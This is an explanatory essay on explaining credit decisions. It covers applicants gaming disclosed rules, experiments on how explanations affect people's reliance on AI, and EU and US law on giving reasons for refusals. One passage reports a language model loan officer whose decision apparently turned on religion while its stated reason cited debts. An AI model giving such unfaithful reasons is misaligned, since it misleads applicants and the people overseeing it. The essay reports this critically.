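If the course cost everyone more than $5,000, nobody would take it, and the employer would have given up a useful signal and gained nothing. If it cost everyone less, everybody would take it, and the employer couldn't tell people apart. The employer might still gain if the course made people better workers, because Wang and colleagues count the firm's payoff as well as its accuracy.

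Wang and colleagues also point out that disclosure can leave applicants worse off. In the example, a skilled applicant could expect $4,000 on average before disclosure, but afterwards she gets $3,000, which is $5,000 minus the $2,000 course. The argument is entirely theoretical. Carnegie Mellon University notes in its summary that the argument also leaves out other reasons for secrecy, including privacy and competition.

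### When secrecy backfires

Keeping a rule secret doesn't stop people from guessing it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, mention a German project that collected people's data in order to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. They study a lender that designs its rule to withstand gaming but doesn't publish it, and they define the price of opacity as:

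error when people respond to their guess − error when they respond to the actual rule

Suppose the lender in the accounts example requires seven accounts but tells nobody. Applicants ask around and conclude that the number is six. Those with four or five accounts open enough to reach six, those who already have six do nothing, and the lender refuses them all. It has refused 200 reliable applicants out of 800, so the price of opacity is 25 percentage points, even though the applicants' guess was off by only one account.

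But the lender could have kept its original five-account rule and not disclosed it. If applicants made no guesses about the rule, it would be right every time and no one would spend any money. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the price of opacity can be negative and that a secret rule can sometimes do better than the best published one. Their case against secrecy is strongest for a lender that has already raised its threshold because it expects applicants to respond correctly.

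They also prove that secrecy must reduce accuracy if the share of applicants who get a different decision because of their wrong guesses is more than about twice the error rate of the best published rule. This condition is easy to satisfy in the example, where the best published rule makes no errors. Loan defaults are much less predictable. If the best published rule were wrong on 20% of applicants, wrong guesses would have to change the decision for more than about 40% before the theorem applied. Secrecy might still reduce accuracy below that level, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

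Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. When each applicant had seen only a few other people's results, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower with the rule hidden than with it published. The gap was still about 4 points when applicants had seen 4,096 results. Applicants with few contacts did worst. One of them would have got her loan if she had left her application unchanged, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged its criteria, changed her details and was refused. The loan requests and the social network were real, but the researchers simulated how people would respond, and they measured accuracy against the site's own risk scores rather than repayment.

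### Evidence from real people

People do respond to rules in practice. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. It also cites a case in Colombia, where manipulation worth about 7% of the national health and social security budget followed after local officials learned the welfare eligibility formula. Neither figure measures how much accuracy was lost.

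Björkegren and colleagues measured that loss in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as Kenyan digital lenders' apps do. In some weeks the researchers paid them to change one behaviour, to measure how easily each behaviour could be changed. Each extra cent of reward per text message led to about 25 more texts, while each extra cent per person called in working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. The researchers then built rules that gave less weight to behaviours that were easy to change.

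In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers varied how much they told people about the rule. Disclosure reduced predictive performance by an average of 23% for standard rules, but by about 8% for manipulation-resistant ones. These figures come from the study's 2020 version and may differ in the revised version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026).

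This is the best field evidence here, but it is a limited guide to lending. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they predicted other things, some very badly. Even before any gaming, simple rules based on three behaviours explained less than 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% in intelligence scores, though they explained 62% in phone activity. A percentage fall from such a low starting point is weak evidence about a good credit model. A lender's applicants would also have more than $10 at stake and more time to learn. On the other hand, making more phone calls doesn't make anyone richer, so the experiment couldn't show the benefits of disclosing a rule that rewards real improvement.

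The experiment exposes a weakness in Milli and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that all ways of looking equally creditworthy are equally difficult. In Kenya, some behaviours were much easier to change than others. A lender there can put less weight on the inputs that are easy to change instead of raising its threshold. If years of on-time payments predicted repayment as well as the number of accounts did, the lender could use those, and reliable applicants wouldn't have to do anything extra to qualify.

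### Publishing a rule and explaining one decision

Nearly all of this research concerns a lender that publishes its whole rule. A letter explaining a decision to one applicant reveals less and arrives too late to affect that application, but it can still affect her next one and those of anyone she shows it to.

How much a refusal letter reveals depends on its wording. An applicant who reads "You have too few accounts" learns that she needs more but not how many, while "With one more account, we would have approved you" gives her the exact number. With a rule as simple as the one about accounts, letters of the second type could do almost as much damage as publishing the rule, because the refused applicants who can afford to game it are those who only just missed the threshold.

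When a model has more inputs, one letter reveals much less of the rule, but people can pool their letters. A counterfactual explanation that states the smallest sufficient change identifies a point on the boundary between refusal and approval. If the model is linear and has 20 numerical inputs, 20 sufficiently varied points determine that boundary exactly, and a large lender sends thousands of letters. A neural network's boundary can be curved, so outsiders would need many more points. A lender that wants to give useful reasons should therefore expect applicants to learn a simple rule eventually, and choose inputs that stay informative after they learn it.

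An honest letter can also prevent some of the wrong guesses that Ghalme and colleagues describe, since a reliable applicant who learns that she needed seven accounts won't stop at six. Wrong guesses become more likely after a false letter, such as one that cites the woman's debts when the real reason was her new job.

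## How explanations affect the decisions people make with AI

An applicant reads the reason for a refusal after the decision, but a loan officer may read one before it. At many lenders the officer can overrule the model, and an explanation might help the officer to judge when to do so. Officers can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer from the model, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. For yes-or-no decisions, the two together determine how often the final decision is right:

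accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

An explanation improves decisions only if it helps people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right about 80 loan applications in 100. A loan officer who reviews its answers accepts 70 of the right ones and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so 80 decisions are right. The lender then adds explanations, and the officer becomes more willing to agree with the model. The officer now accepts 74 right answers but rejects only six wrong ones, so 80 decisions are still right.

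### Explanations that make people agree

Early experiments often missed this distinction because they used an AI far more accurate than the participants. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites a study on fake hotel reviews in which people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so anything that persuaded people to agree with it would have looked helpful.

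Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the US law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions. Participants could earn a bonus for high scores, but on the reviews, always agreeing with the AI was not enough to earn it.

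On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and people who also saw an explanation of that answer reached 88%, not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. For beer reviews and law questions, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, much as in the loan officer example. For book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot its mistakes on books.

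Better explanations didn't solve the problem. When a researcher chose the highlighted phrases by hand, accuracy on the reviews didn't improve significantly, although more people said the AI had been useful (70% on the beer reviews, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence). For the law questions, a researcher wrote an argument for every option, including the wrong ones, so participants who received a wrong answer also received an argument for it. The same might happen to a loan officer using a language model that produces a justification for any answer it gives.

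### Seeing the whole calculation

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when people can see the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw its calculation, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two inputs or eight. The prediction was the same in all versions for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

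People who saw the clear two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments than other participants did, although their own adjustments made their estimates worse on average. The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the calculation corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Judging from the test statistics, the gap was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment, 0.3 in the second and just under 0.4 in the fourth, which is a small to moderate effect.

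This is odd, because the calculation on the screen contained the cause of the mistake, and the researchers had used it to find apartments that the model would misprice. They think the numbers distracted people from the apartment, and two results support this explanation. The gap vanished in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before learning there was a model, and in the fourth when a message warned people about the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms.

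These findings are consistent with the pneumonia case, where doctors spotted a dangerous rule about asthma because they could read the model. Someone checking a model for faults can take time over each term, whereas an officer with a queue of applications has to consider the model and the applicant together. The participants were also laypeople, paid a flat fee whether or not they got a price right.

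### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians in a 2023 trial published in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, the clinicians read short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians (226) also saw explanations.

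*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, compared with using no AI. The predictions, rather than the explanations, may account for most of that gain. Biased predictions cut accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm.

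The explanations could have exposed the bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed that the model was using bone density to diagnose a lung problem had good reason to ignore it. The trial used written cases, and doctors might check more carefully with a real patient, but the results support Ghassemi's doubts about giving explanations to doctors at the bedside.

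### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people accept an AI's wrong answers when checking them isn't worth the effort. If reading an explanation takes as long as doing the task, most people will do neither. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

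A study of 731 people used mazes to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to over-reliance. In large mazes, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate, although the researchers hadn't planned the accuracy analysis in advance. Writing the same route out as "left, up, right, up" didn't help, presumably because following it was tedious. In another experiment, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

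In the most extreme version, the AI's route turned blue wherever it went through a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.

These results show that explanations can work, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. Every wrong answer came with a route that went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route would find the mistake. The reasons for refusing a loan are rarely that easy to check. A loan officer can confirm that the woman's debts are real, but not that she would have defaulted.

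The effect of an explanation also depends on what the reader already knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies to estimate how much useful information the explanations added to what people already had. In one, people tried to detect deceptive text, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged the sentiment of a text, and the explanations contained little they couldn't see for themselves and barely helped. But people working alone are often little better than chance at detecting deception, so some of the gain in the first study may have come from accepting the AI's more accurate answers.

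### Results from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent analysis is *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which covers 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people who saw explanations under 16 conditions. It compares showing people explanations with a method in which a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person decides when the two disagree. Answering separately was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Among expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve accuracy over plain AI advice, while answering separately raised it by three percentage points.

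The comparison isn't entirely fair to explanations, since the alternative sometimes needs a second person. The alternative also did worse in some comparisons on fake hotel reviews, where the tie-breaker is nearly guessing and so adds little. Some of the data come from earlier experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy substantially, to 49.8%, but the explanation had no detectable further effect (p = .960). It did raise their average confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so if that figure held for these questions, participants would have done much better by accepting every AI answer. Their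 main problem was under-reliance, which the explanations did not correct. However, participants had already answered twice before seeing the explanation, which may have made them reluctant to change their answer.

Language models raise a further worry because they can write a persuasive explanation for any answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared neutral explanations with ones designed to persuade. Of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction, 24 (30%) were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones. The analysis was exploratory, and the groups seem small for detecting modest differences. Still, the result gives developers a reason to be careful about training models on what readers find convincing.

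An explanation can also be true of the model and still mislead people. Rerunning a model can confirm a counterfactual explanation, for example, without showing that the model's answer is right. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), participants used an AI to predict the outcomes of business processes. Among those who perceived the AI as less accurate, counterfactual explanations raised agreement with it from 3.16 to 3.48, and the researchers suspect that over-reliance made these participants' decisions worse. Feature attributions lowered agreement regardless of perceived accuracy.

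Given the recent evidence, a lender has little reason to expect explanations alone to make its loan officers more accurate. Explanations might still help when an officer can use them to check a fact, and none of these experiments tested real loan officers on real applications.

### Whether explanations use up attention

In January 2026, Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, proposed a general theory of why explanations sometimes do harm. They suggest that each explanation makes people question their own judgement, which takes up working memory and gradually wears down their sense of control. The model has four parts:

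1. A person starts with a sense of control, A, set at 1.
2. The amount of explanation, I, runs from 0 to 5 and sets the average rate at which A grows or shrinks.
3. Random changes in attention push A up or down.
4. If A falls to a certain threshold, the person stops using the AI. The threshold is lower for people with more working memory, so they last longer.

With the numbers that Margondai and Mouloua chose, the average rate is:

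μ(I) = 0.10 − 0.05 I − 0.01 I²

The rate becomes negative when I rises above about 1.5. At I = 4 it is −0.26, and the model predicts that an average person will give up after about 25 minutes. Margondai and Mouloua conclude that an AI system should explain itself while users are fresh and stop explaining when they tire. In their simulations, this policy gave an average decision quality of 7.8, compared with 6.4 for constant explanation and 4.1 for none.

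No people took part, however. Margondai and Mouloua say their simulations "confirmed all predictions", but the simulated users followed the same equations that produced the predictions. The researchers also chose the numbers to reproduce a pattern in which a moderate amount of explanation works best, and built that pattern into their formula for decision quality, so the simulations were almost certain to show it. Their results don't quite match the formula either. With their stated numbers, the formula peaks at an explanation level of about 3.5, but the peak is at 2 in their table of results. They say tests with people are under way.

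Existing experiments support only part of the theory. The apartment study suggests that too much information can distract people. But the theory predicts that overloaded people will accept fewer of the AI's recommendations, whereas the people who saw the model's calculation went along with its large mistakes more. The theory also covers only the amount of explanation people get, so it doesn't obviously explain why highlighting a route in the mazes reduced over-reliance but describing the same route in writing did not.

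### What people choose when they can't have both

People may want explanations for reasons other than better decisions, so researchers have asked them how much accuracy they would give up for explanations. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), Van der Veer and colleagues asked two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors were given three AI systems, and the more accurate ones explained less. They chose between these systems in two medical settings, in hiring, and in criminal justice.

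In the medical settings, the jurors preferred accuracy. In hiring and criminal justice, they valued explanation as much as accuracy or more. Those who favoured accuracy pointed to the consequences of a wrong decision and to more efficient services. Those who favoured explanation said it would help people improve their prospects and make bias easier to find. These reasons fit the difference between the settings, since a rejected job applicant can use an explanation in the next application, while a patient with a stroke mostly needs the right treatment quickly.

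Nussberger and colleagues surveyed 2,475 people across seven studies for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). People wanted AI systems to be interpretable, especially when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce. But in those same cases, they put accuracy first when the two conflicted.

The surveys seem to conflict with the juries' view of criminal justice, where the stakes are high. The jurors had days to hear evidence and argue, and may have thought of uses for an explanation that don't occur to someone filling in a questionnaire. Thirty-six jurors are also too few to represent a country. A refused borrower can apply again, which makes a loan more like a job application than a stroke, so the juries' answer may be the better guide to what she would want. But both studies asked people to assume that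 more explanation meant less accuracy, and for many loan decisions a readable model is about as accurate as an opaque one.

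## What the law asks for

In the United States and the European Union, an applicant who is refused a loan has a legal right to a reason, whether or not explanations improve decisions. The same laws also require accuracy, but they rarely require a model to predict well. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires firms to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. This protects an applicant whose file still lists a loan she has paid off, but does little for one whose file is correct and who the model wrongly predicts will default.

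None of these laws specifies how much accuracy a lender should give up for a better explanation. In practice, explanation comes first, because the duties to explain have no exception for more accurate models. A lender that can't explain its most accurate model must find a way to explain it or use a different one.

### A refused phone contract

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide it. The agency had told her only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data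 about her equal weight. It argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019. The agency still disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again. By then there were clear signs that the agency's information was false. The score it had sent her indicated very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay even €10 a month.

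The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least the data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check these, the expert thought the agency should also list the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the Court of Justice what counts as meaningful information, and whether it must be enough for a person to verify that the decision was based on it. The Vienna court warned that otherwise any firm could give incorrect information.

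In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so the explanation must be faithful to the processing. It must also be concise, intelligible and easy to access. The Court reached this reading partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in some languages and importance in others, and the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other.

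Handing over the algorithm is therefore not enough. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be concise and intelligible, and that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a firm from explaining it. The GDPR gives people a right to challenge automated decisions, and the Court reasoned that they can't use it properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision. A printout of a hundred decision trees would not help CK understand those reasons, but a scorecard with three deductions probably would, and nothing in the judgment stops a lender from sending one.

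The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states the extent to which different data would have changed the result. A lender can produce one for an opaque model, so the judgment doesn't force anyone to use an interpretable model. Lenders still face some uncertainty, because a statement like "With $200 a month less in debt payments, we would have approved you" can be true without describing much of the procedure, and the Court left the Vienna court to decide whether such a statement was sufficient.

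Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. This protects the lender's formula from competitors and from applicants who would game it, while an independent authority or court can still compare the formula with the explanation.

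The Court was less direct about whether CK herself must be able to verify what she was told. It held that the agency had to explain the difference between the two results and how it had reached the real one. A false explanation is therefore unlawful, and its recipient can demand a true one, but she first has to suspect that the explanation she received is false. CK had grounds for suspicion because an excellent score makes no sense as a reason for a refusal, but the woman who wants a car loan would expect to read "too much debt" and would have no reason to doubt it.

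### Other European rules

The right that CK relied on covers decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 of the GDPR allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the firm must at least let the person state her view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

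In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. This makes it harder for a lender to avoid these rules by having a loan officer sign each refusal, though how strongly a particular lender draws on the score is still open to argument.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, avoids much of that argument. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, give her own view, and ask the lender to review its decision. The wording stresses intelligibility more than faithfulness. But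 an account that doesn't match the assessment the lender made would hardly count as an explanation of it, and a court would probably read the article in light of CK's case.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires such systems to be appropriately accurate, without setting a figure. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for the firms that use them to interpret their output, and requires the developer's instructions to state how accurate they are. A developer has to satisfy both articles, but the words "appropriately" and "enough" leave it a good deal of freedom to trade accuracy against transparency. The 2026 Omnibus amendments postponed both requirements for credit scoring until 2 December 2027.

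Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives her that right. This right is weaker than it sounds, because a lender could tell her, "We refused you mainly because the system gave you a low score." That describes the system's role truthfully, and the lender might argue that it also covers the main element of the decision, but she would still not know why the score was low.

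### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

That answer would not be enough under American law. Under Regulation B, set out in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she fell short of the qualifying score or its internal standards.

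The CFPB's official commentary has strict requirements for faithfulness but asks for little intelligibility. A lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for refusing a loan. It must name the actual factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant won't see what that has to do with repaying the loan. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It may give more than four reasons, though according to the commentary a longer list is unlikely to help.

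A bank refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident who had a strong credit score, a stable job and enough income, because it couldn't be confident that the income would continue. It asked the ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) whether it should give "insufficient income" as the reason. The journal advised against this because the applicant's current income was sufficient, so the reason would be inaccurate under Regulation B. "Immigration status" would also be wrong unless it was the actual reason. The journal suggested saying that the bank could not determine whether the income would continue.

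In that case the bank knew its own reason. A lender that uses a scoring model has to work out which factors were the principal ones, and the commentary allows more than one method. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants, and then report the factors on which she fell furthest below that average.

These two methods can produce different letters, even for the scorecard that took 30 points from the woman for her debts and 20 for her new job. The first method compares her with applicants who barely passed. The pass mark is 60, but the lowest possible passing score is 70, which applicants get by losing 30 points for debts alone. She did as well as they did on debts and 20 points worse on her job, so the letter would give her job as the only reason. The second method compares her with the average applicant.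 Suppose 30% of all applicants have high debts and 40% have a new job, so that the average loss is nine points for debts and eight for time in the job. She did 21 points worse than average on debts and 12 points worse on her job, so the letter would list her debts first. A careful lender would report both reasons, because neither alone would have brought her below 60.

Both methods also assume that each factor has its own score, which is true of a scorecard or an additive model but not of a random forest. A lender that uses a random forest has to estimate the scores, perhaps with SHAP, and then argue that the results are "substantially similar" to those of an accepted method. The regulation has no exception for estimates that turn out to be wrong.

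A language model that acts as a loan officer fits even less well. When a person judges the application, the commentary requires the reasons to relate to factors that person "actually reviewed". Claude Sonnet 4 plainly reviewed the debt-to-income ratio in the two applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, so a letter citing the ratio would pass that test. The letter would fail the separate requirement to give the principal reason, but only a lender that had compared the two applications would know.

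### What the consumer regulator has withdrawn

The CFPB once gave more direct guidance on complex models. In one circular, it told lenders they had to give precise reasons even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons themselves, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*. In a second, it said lenders using AI often could not rely on the checklist of reasons on the regulation's sample forms, according to the summary in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023).

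The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that in May 2026 the bureau issued a new Circular 2026-03 on complex algorithms. This may be a mix-up with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, which has nearly the same number and subject, so it would be unwise to rely on the report.

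The regulation still contains the duty that the circulars interpreted, so withdrawing them did not create an exception for complex models. Lenders no longer have a clear statement that complexity is no excuse, and they may reasonably expect the bureau to be less interested in enforcing the duty, but they still have to comply with it.

The bureau has also amended Regulation B. The changes took effect on 21 July 2026, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists none to the duty to give reasons. The amendments remove the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that harmed one group more than others, even if the lender didn't intend it. This weakens Krishnan's argument that regulators can check an opaque model for discrimination by comparing its results across groups. They can still make the comparison, but an unequal result now proves less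 under Regulation B, so the actual reasons for individual refusals matter more.

Some states are adding their own duties. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. If AI leads to a refusal, they must show the customer all the data it used and give her a way to correct mistakes. The woman with the paid-off loan could then find the error in the data herself, even if the letter gave the wrong reason. This would not help her if the data were correct and the mistake was in how the model used them.

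### How bank supervisors treat models

Bank supervisors care about a model's accuracy because bad lending can ruin a bank. In April 2026 the three main US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It advises banks to compare a model's predictions with what later happened, to have independent experts challenge the model, and to be careful about using it for a new purpose. It also warns that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if it is misapplied, as the pneumonia network would have been.

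Explanation is only a small part of the guidance. A bank may use "interpretability measures" to check that a model's design makes sense, or it may benchmark the model against others, which requires no explanation. The guidance concerns what the bank understands about its model, not what it tells an applicant.

A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which acts on its own, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to decide what controls these systems need. A random forest that scores loans is therefore covered, but a language model that reads the same applications is not, even though language models are the kind of model whose stated reasons are hardest to check. Regulation B applies to the letters applicants receive in either case.

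The exclusion may have little practical effect for now, since the guidance isn't enforceable for any model. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they may if the bank's poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds. It also rescinded a 1997 document on how to examine credit scoring models.

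By contrast, the Canadian banking supervisor's guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, explicitly includes AI and machine-learning models. Like the US guidance, it covers how a bank controls its own models and gives a refused applicant no right to an explanation.

### Whether a plausible false reason could comply

| Rule | Must the explanation be faithful? | Must it be intelligible? | Who could discover that it is false? |
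|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after CK's case | Yes, expressly | Yes, expressly | A data protection authority or court |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | By implication | Yes, expressly | The lender, if she asks for a review; a court |
| AI Act, Article 86 | By implication, but it may stop at the system's role | Yes, expressly | A court or regulator |
| Regulation B | Yes, expressly | Only in part: specific, but without how or why | A regulator, or a court if she sues |
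| US bank guidance | No explanation to the applicant | No | Not applicable |

The first four rules all prohibit a lender from sending a plausible but false reason, but a lender could easily do so without being caught. The applicant is not listed in the last column because she usually cannot check the reason, and the parties listed there will check only if something prompts them to.

Unintentional error is probably a greater danger than deliberate deception. A lender can choose a standard explanation tool, document it carefully and still send some applicants letters with false reasons, because the tool's estimates were wrong for them. Its compliance department may have confirmed that the method is accepted without testing any letters against the model. The law forbids false letters but doesn't specify how to test for them or how many errors a regulator would tolerate.

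### How finance professionals rank the demands

In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) asked 20 people who work with AI in finance to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and to explain their rankings. They interviewed the participants, most of whom worked for European institutions, between April and November 2025. They used the rankings to start a conversation and did not analyse them statistically.

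Participants treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions. They saw little point in a system that gave wrong answers, and one who certifies AI systems said that a system without explainability "would just not get the approval". Some ranked compliance low because they took it for granted, not because they thought it unimportant, and one ranked accuracy low because any model their bank allowed was already stable and predictable. Ease of understanding mostly determined whether colleagues would use a system, and some participants would accept lower accuracy to make a system easier to understand.

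Evite and colleagues call this a trilemma between accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding. That seems the wrong word, because a trilemma would force firms to give up one of the three, but the participants mostly described requirements a system has to meet together. The categories also overlap, since someone who ranks compliance above ease of understanding may still value explanation highly because the law requires it.

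Two participants from the same bank said that European authorities don't allow black-box models, such as neural networks, in decision-making. The EU laws described above contain no such ban, so they may have been describing what supervisors will approve in practice, or their own bank's caution. A participant whose bank used an opaque credit model in Asia reported that the model had expanded the bank's credit card base by 40%. Another said that regulators in Asia rarely asked how a model worked. These are individual, unverified accounts, but they suggest that strict rules influence which models banks choose.

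The interviews also show that a faithful reason can become false when it is rewritten for people who don't know the model. The participant with the Asian credit model found that business staff couldn't understand SHAP charts, and had to translate them by hand into simpler categories. Another used language models to put SHAP values into plain words. A third warned that such text may have little to do with the model's input, and that someone has to keep checking it by hand. The applicant sees only the final version. If the rewriting turns "time in job" into "financial instability", the lender has sent her an inaccurate reason, even if the SHAP values were right.

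## Proposals for regulated decisions

The law forbids lenders from giving false reasons for refusing an application, but a refused applicant can rarely tell when a reason is false. Even a true reason may not help her show that the refusal was a mistake. Five recent proposals each address part of this problem.

### Evidence for an appeal

An applicant who was refused a loan and accepts that she would probably have defaulted wants recourse, meaning a change she can make so that she gets the loan and repays it. If she thinks she would have repaid, she wants to contest the refusal and needs evidence that the lender was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual explanations were built for recourse and give her very little evidence for an appeal.

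They judge a decision by the lender's own standards. A lender wants to approve people who will repay, but it can't know who they are, so it approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above a cut-off. A refusal misjudges the evidence if:

p(x) > τ but p̂(x̃) ≤ τ

Here x is the applicant's true data and x̃ is the data in the lender's file. p is the true chance that someone with given data repays, p̂ is the model's estimate, and τ is the cut-off for approval. Suppose the cut-off is 80%, and 90 in 100 people with the applicant's true data repay. Refusing her is then a mistake, and either the model underestimated her chance or her file was wrong. She only has to argue that the lender misapplied the cut-off, not that the cut-off is unfair. Freiesleben and colleagues think this helps because most disputes are negotiated out of court.

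Explanations can reveal mistakes when they conflict with common sense. In public German credit records, a model refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't help, so the model must be wrong somewhere, but the refusal may still be right. Suppose the cut-off is 50% and a model doubles everyone's true chance of repaying. It refuses a woman whose true chance is 20%, because it scores her at 40%, and approves a very similar man whose true chance is 26%, because it scores him at 52%. A counterfactual explanation of her refusal would expose a mistake, but the mistake is the man's approval, since his true chance is also below the cut-off.

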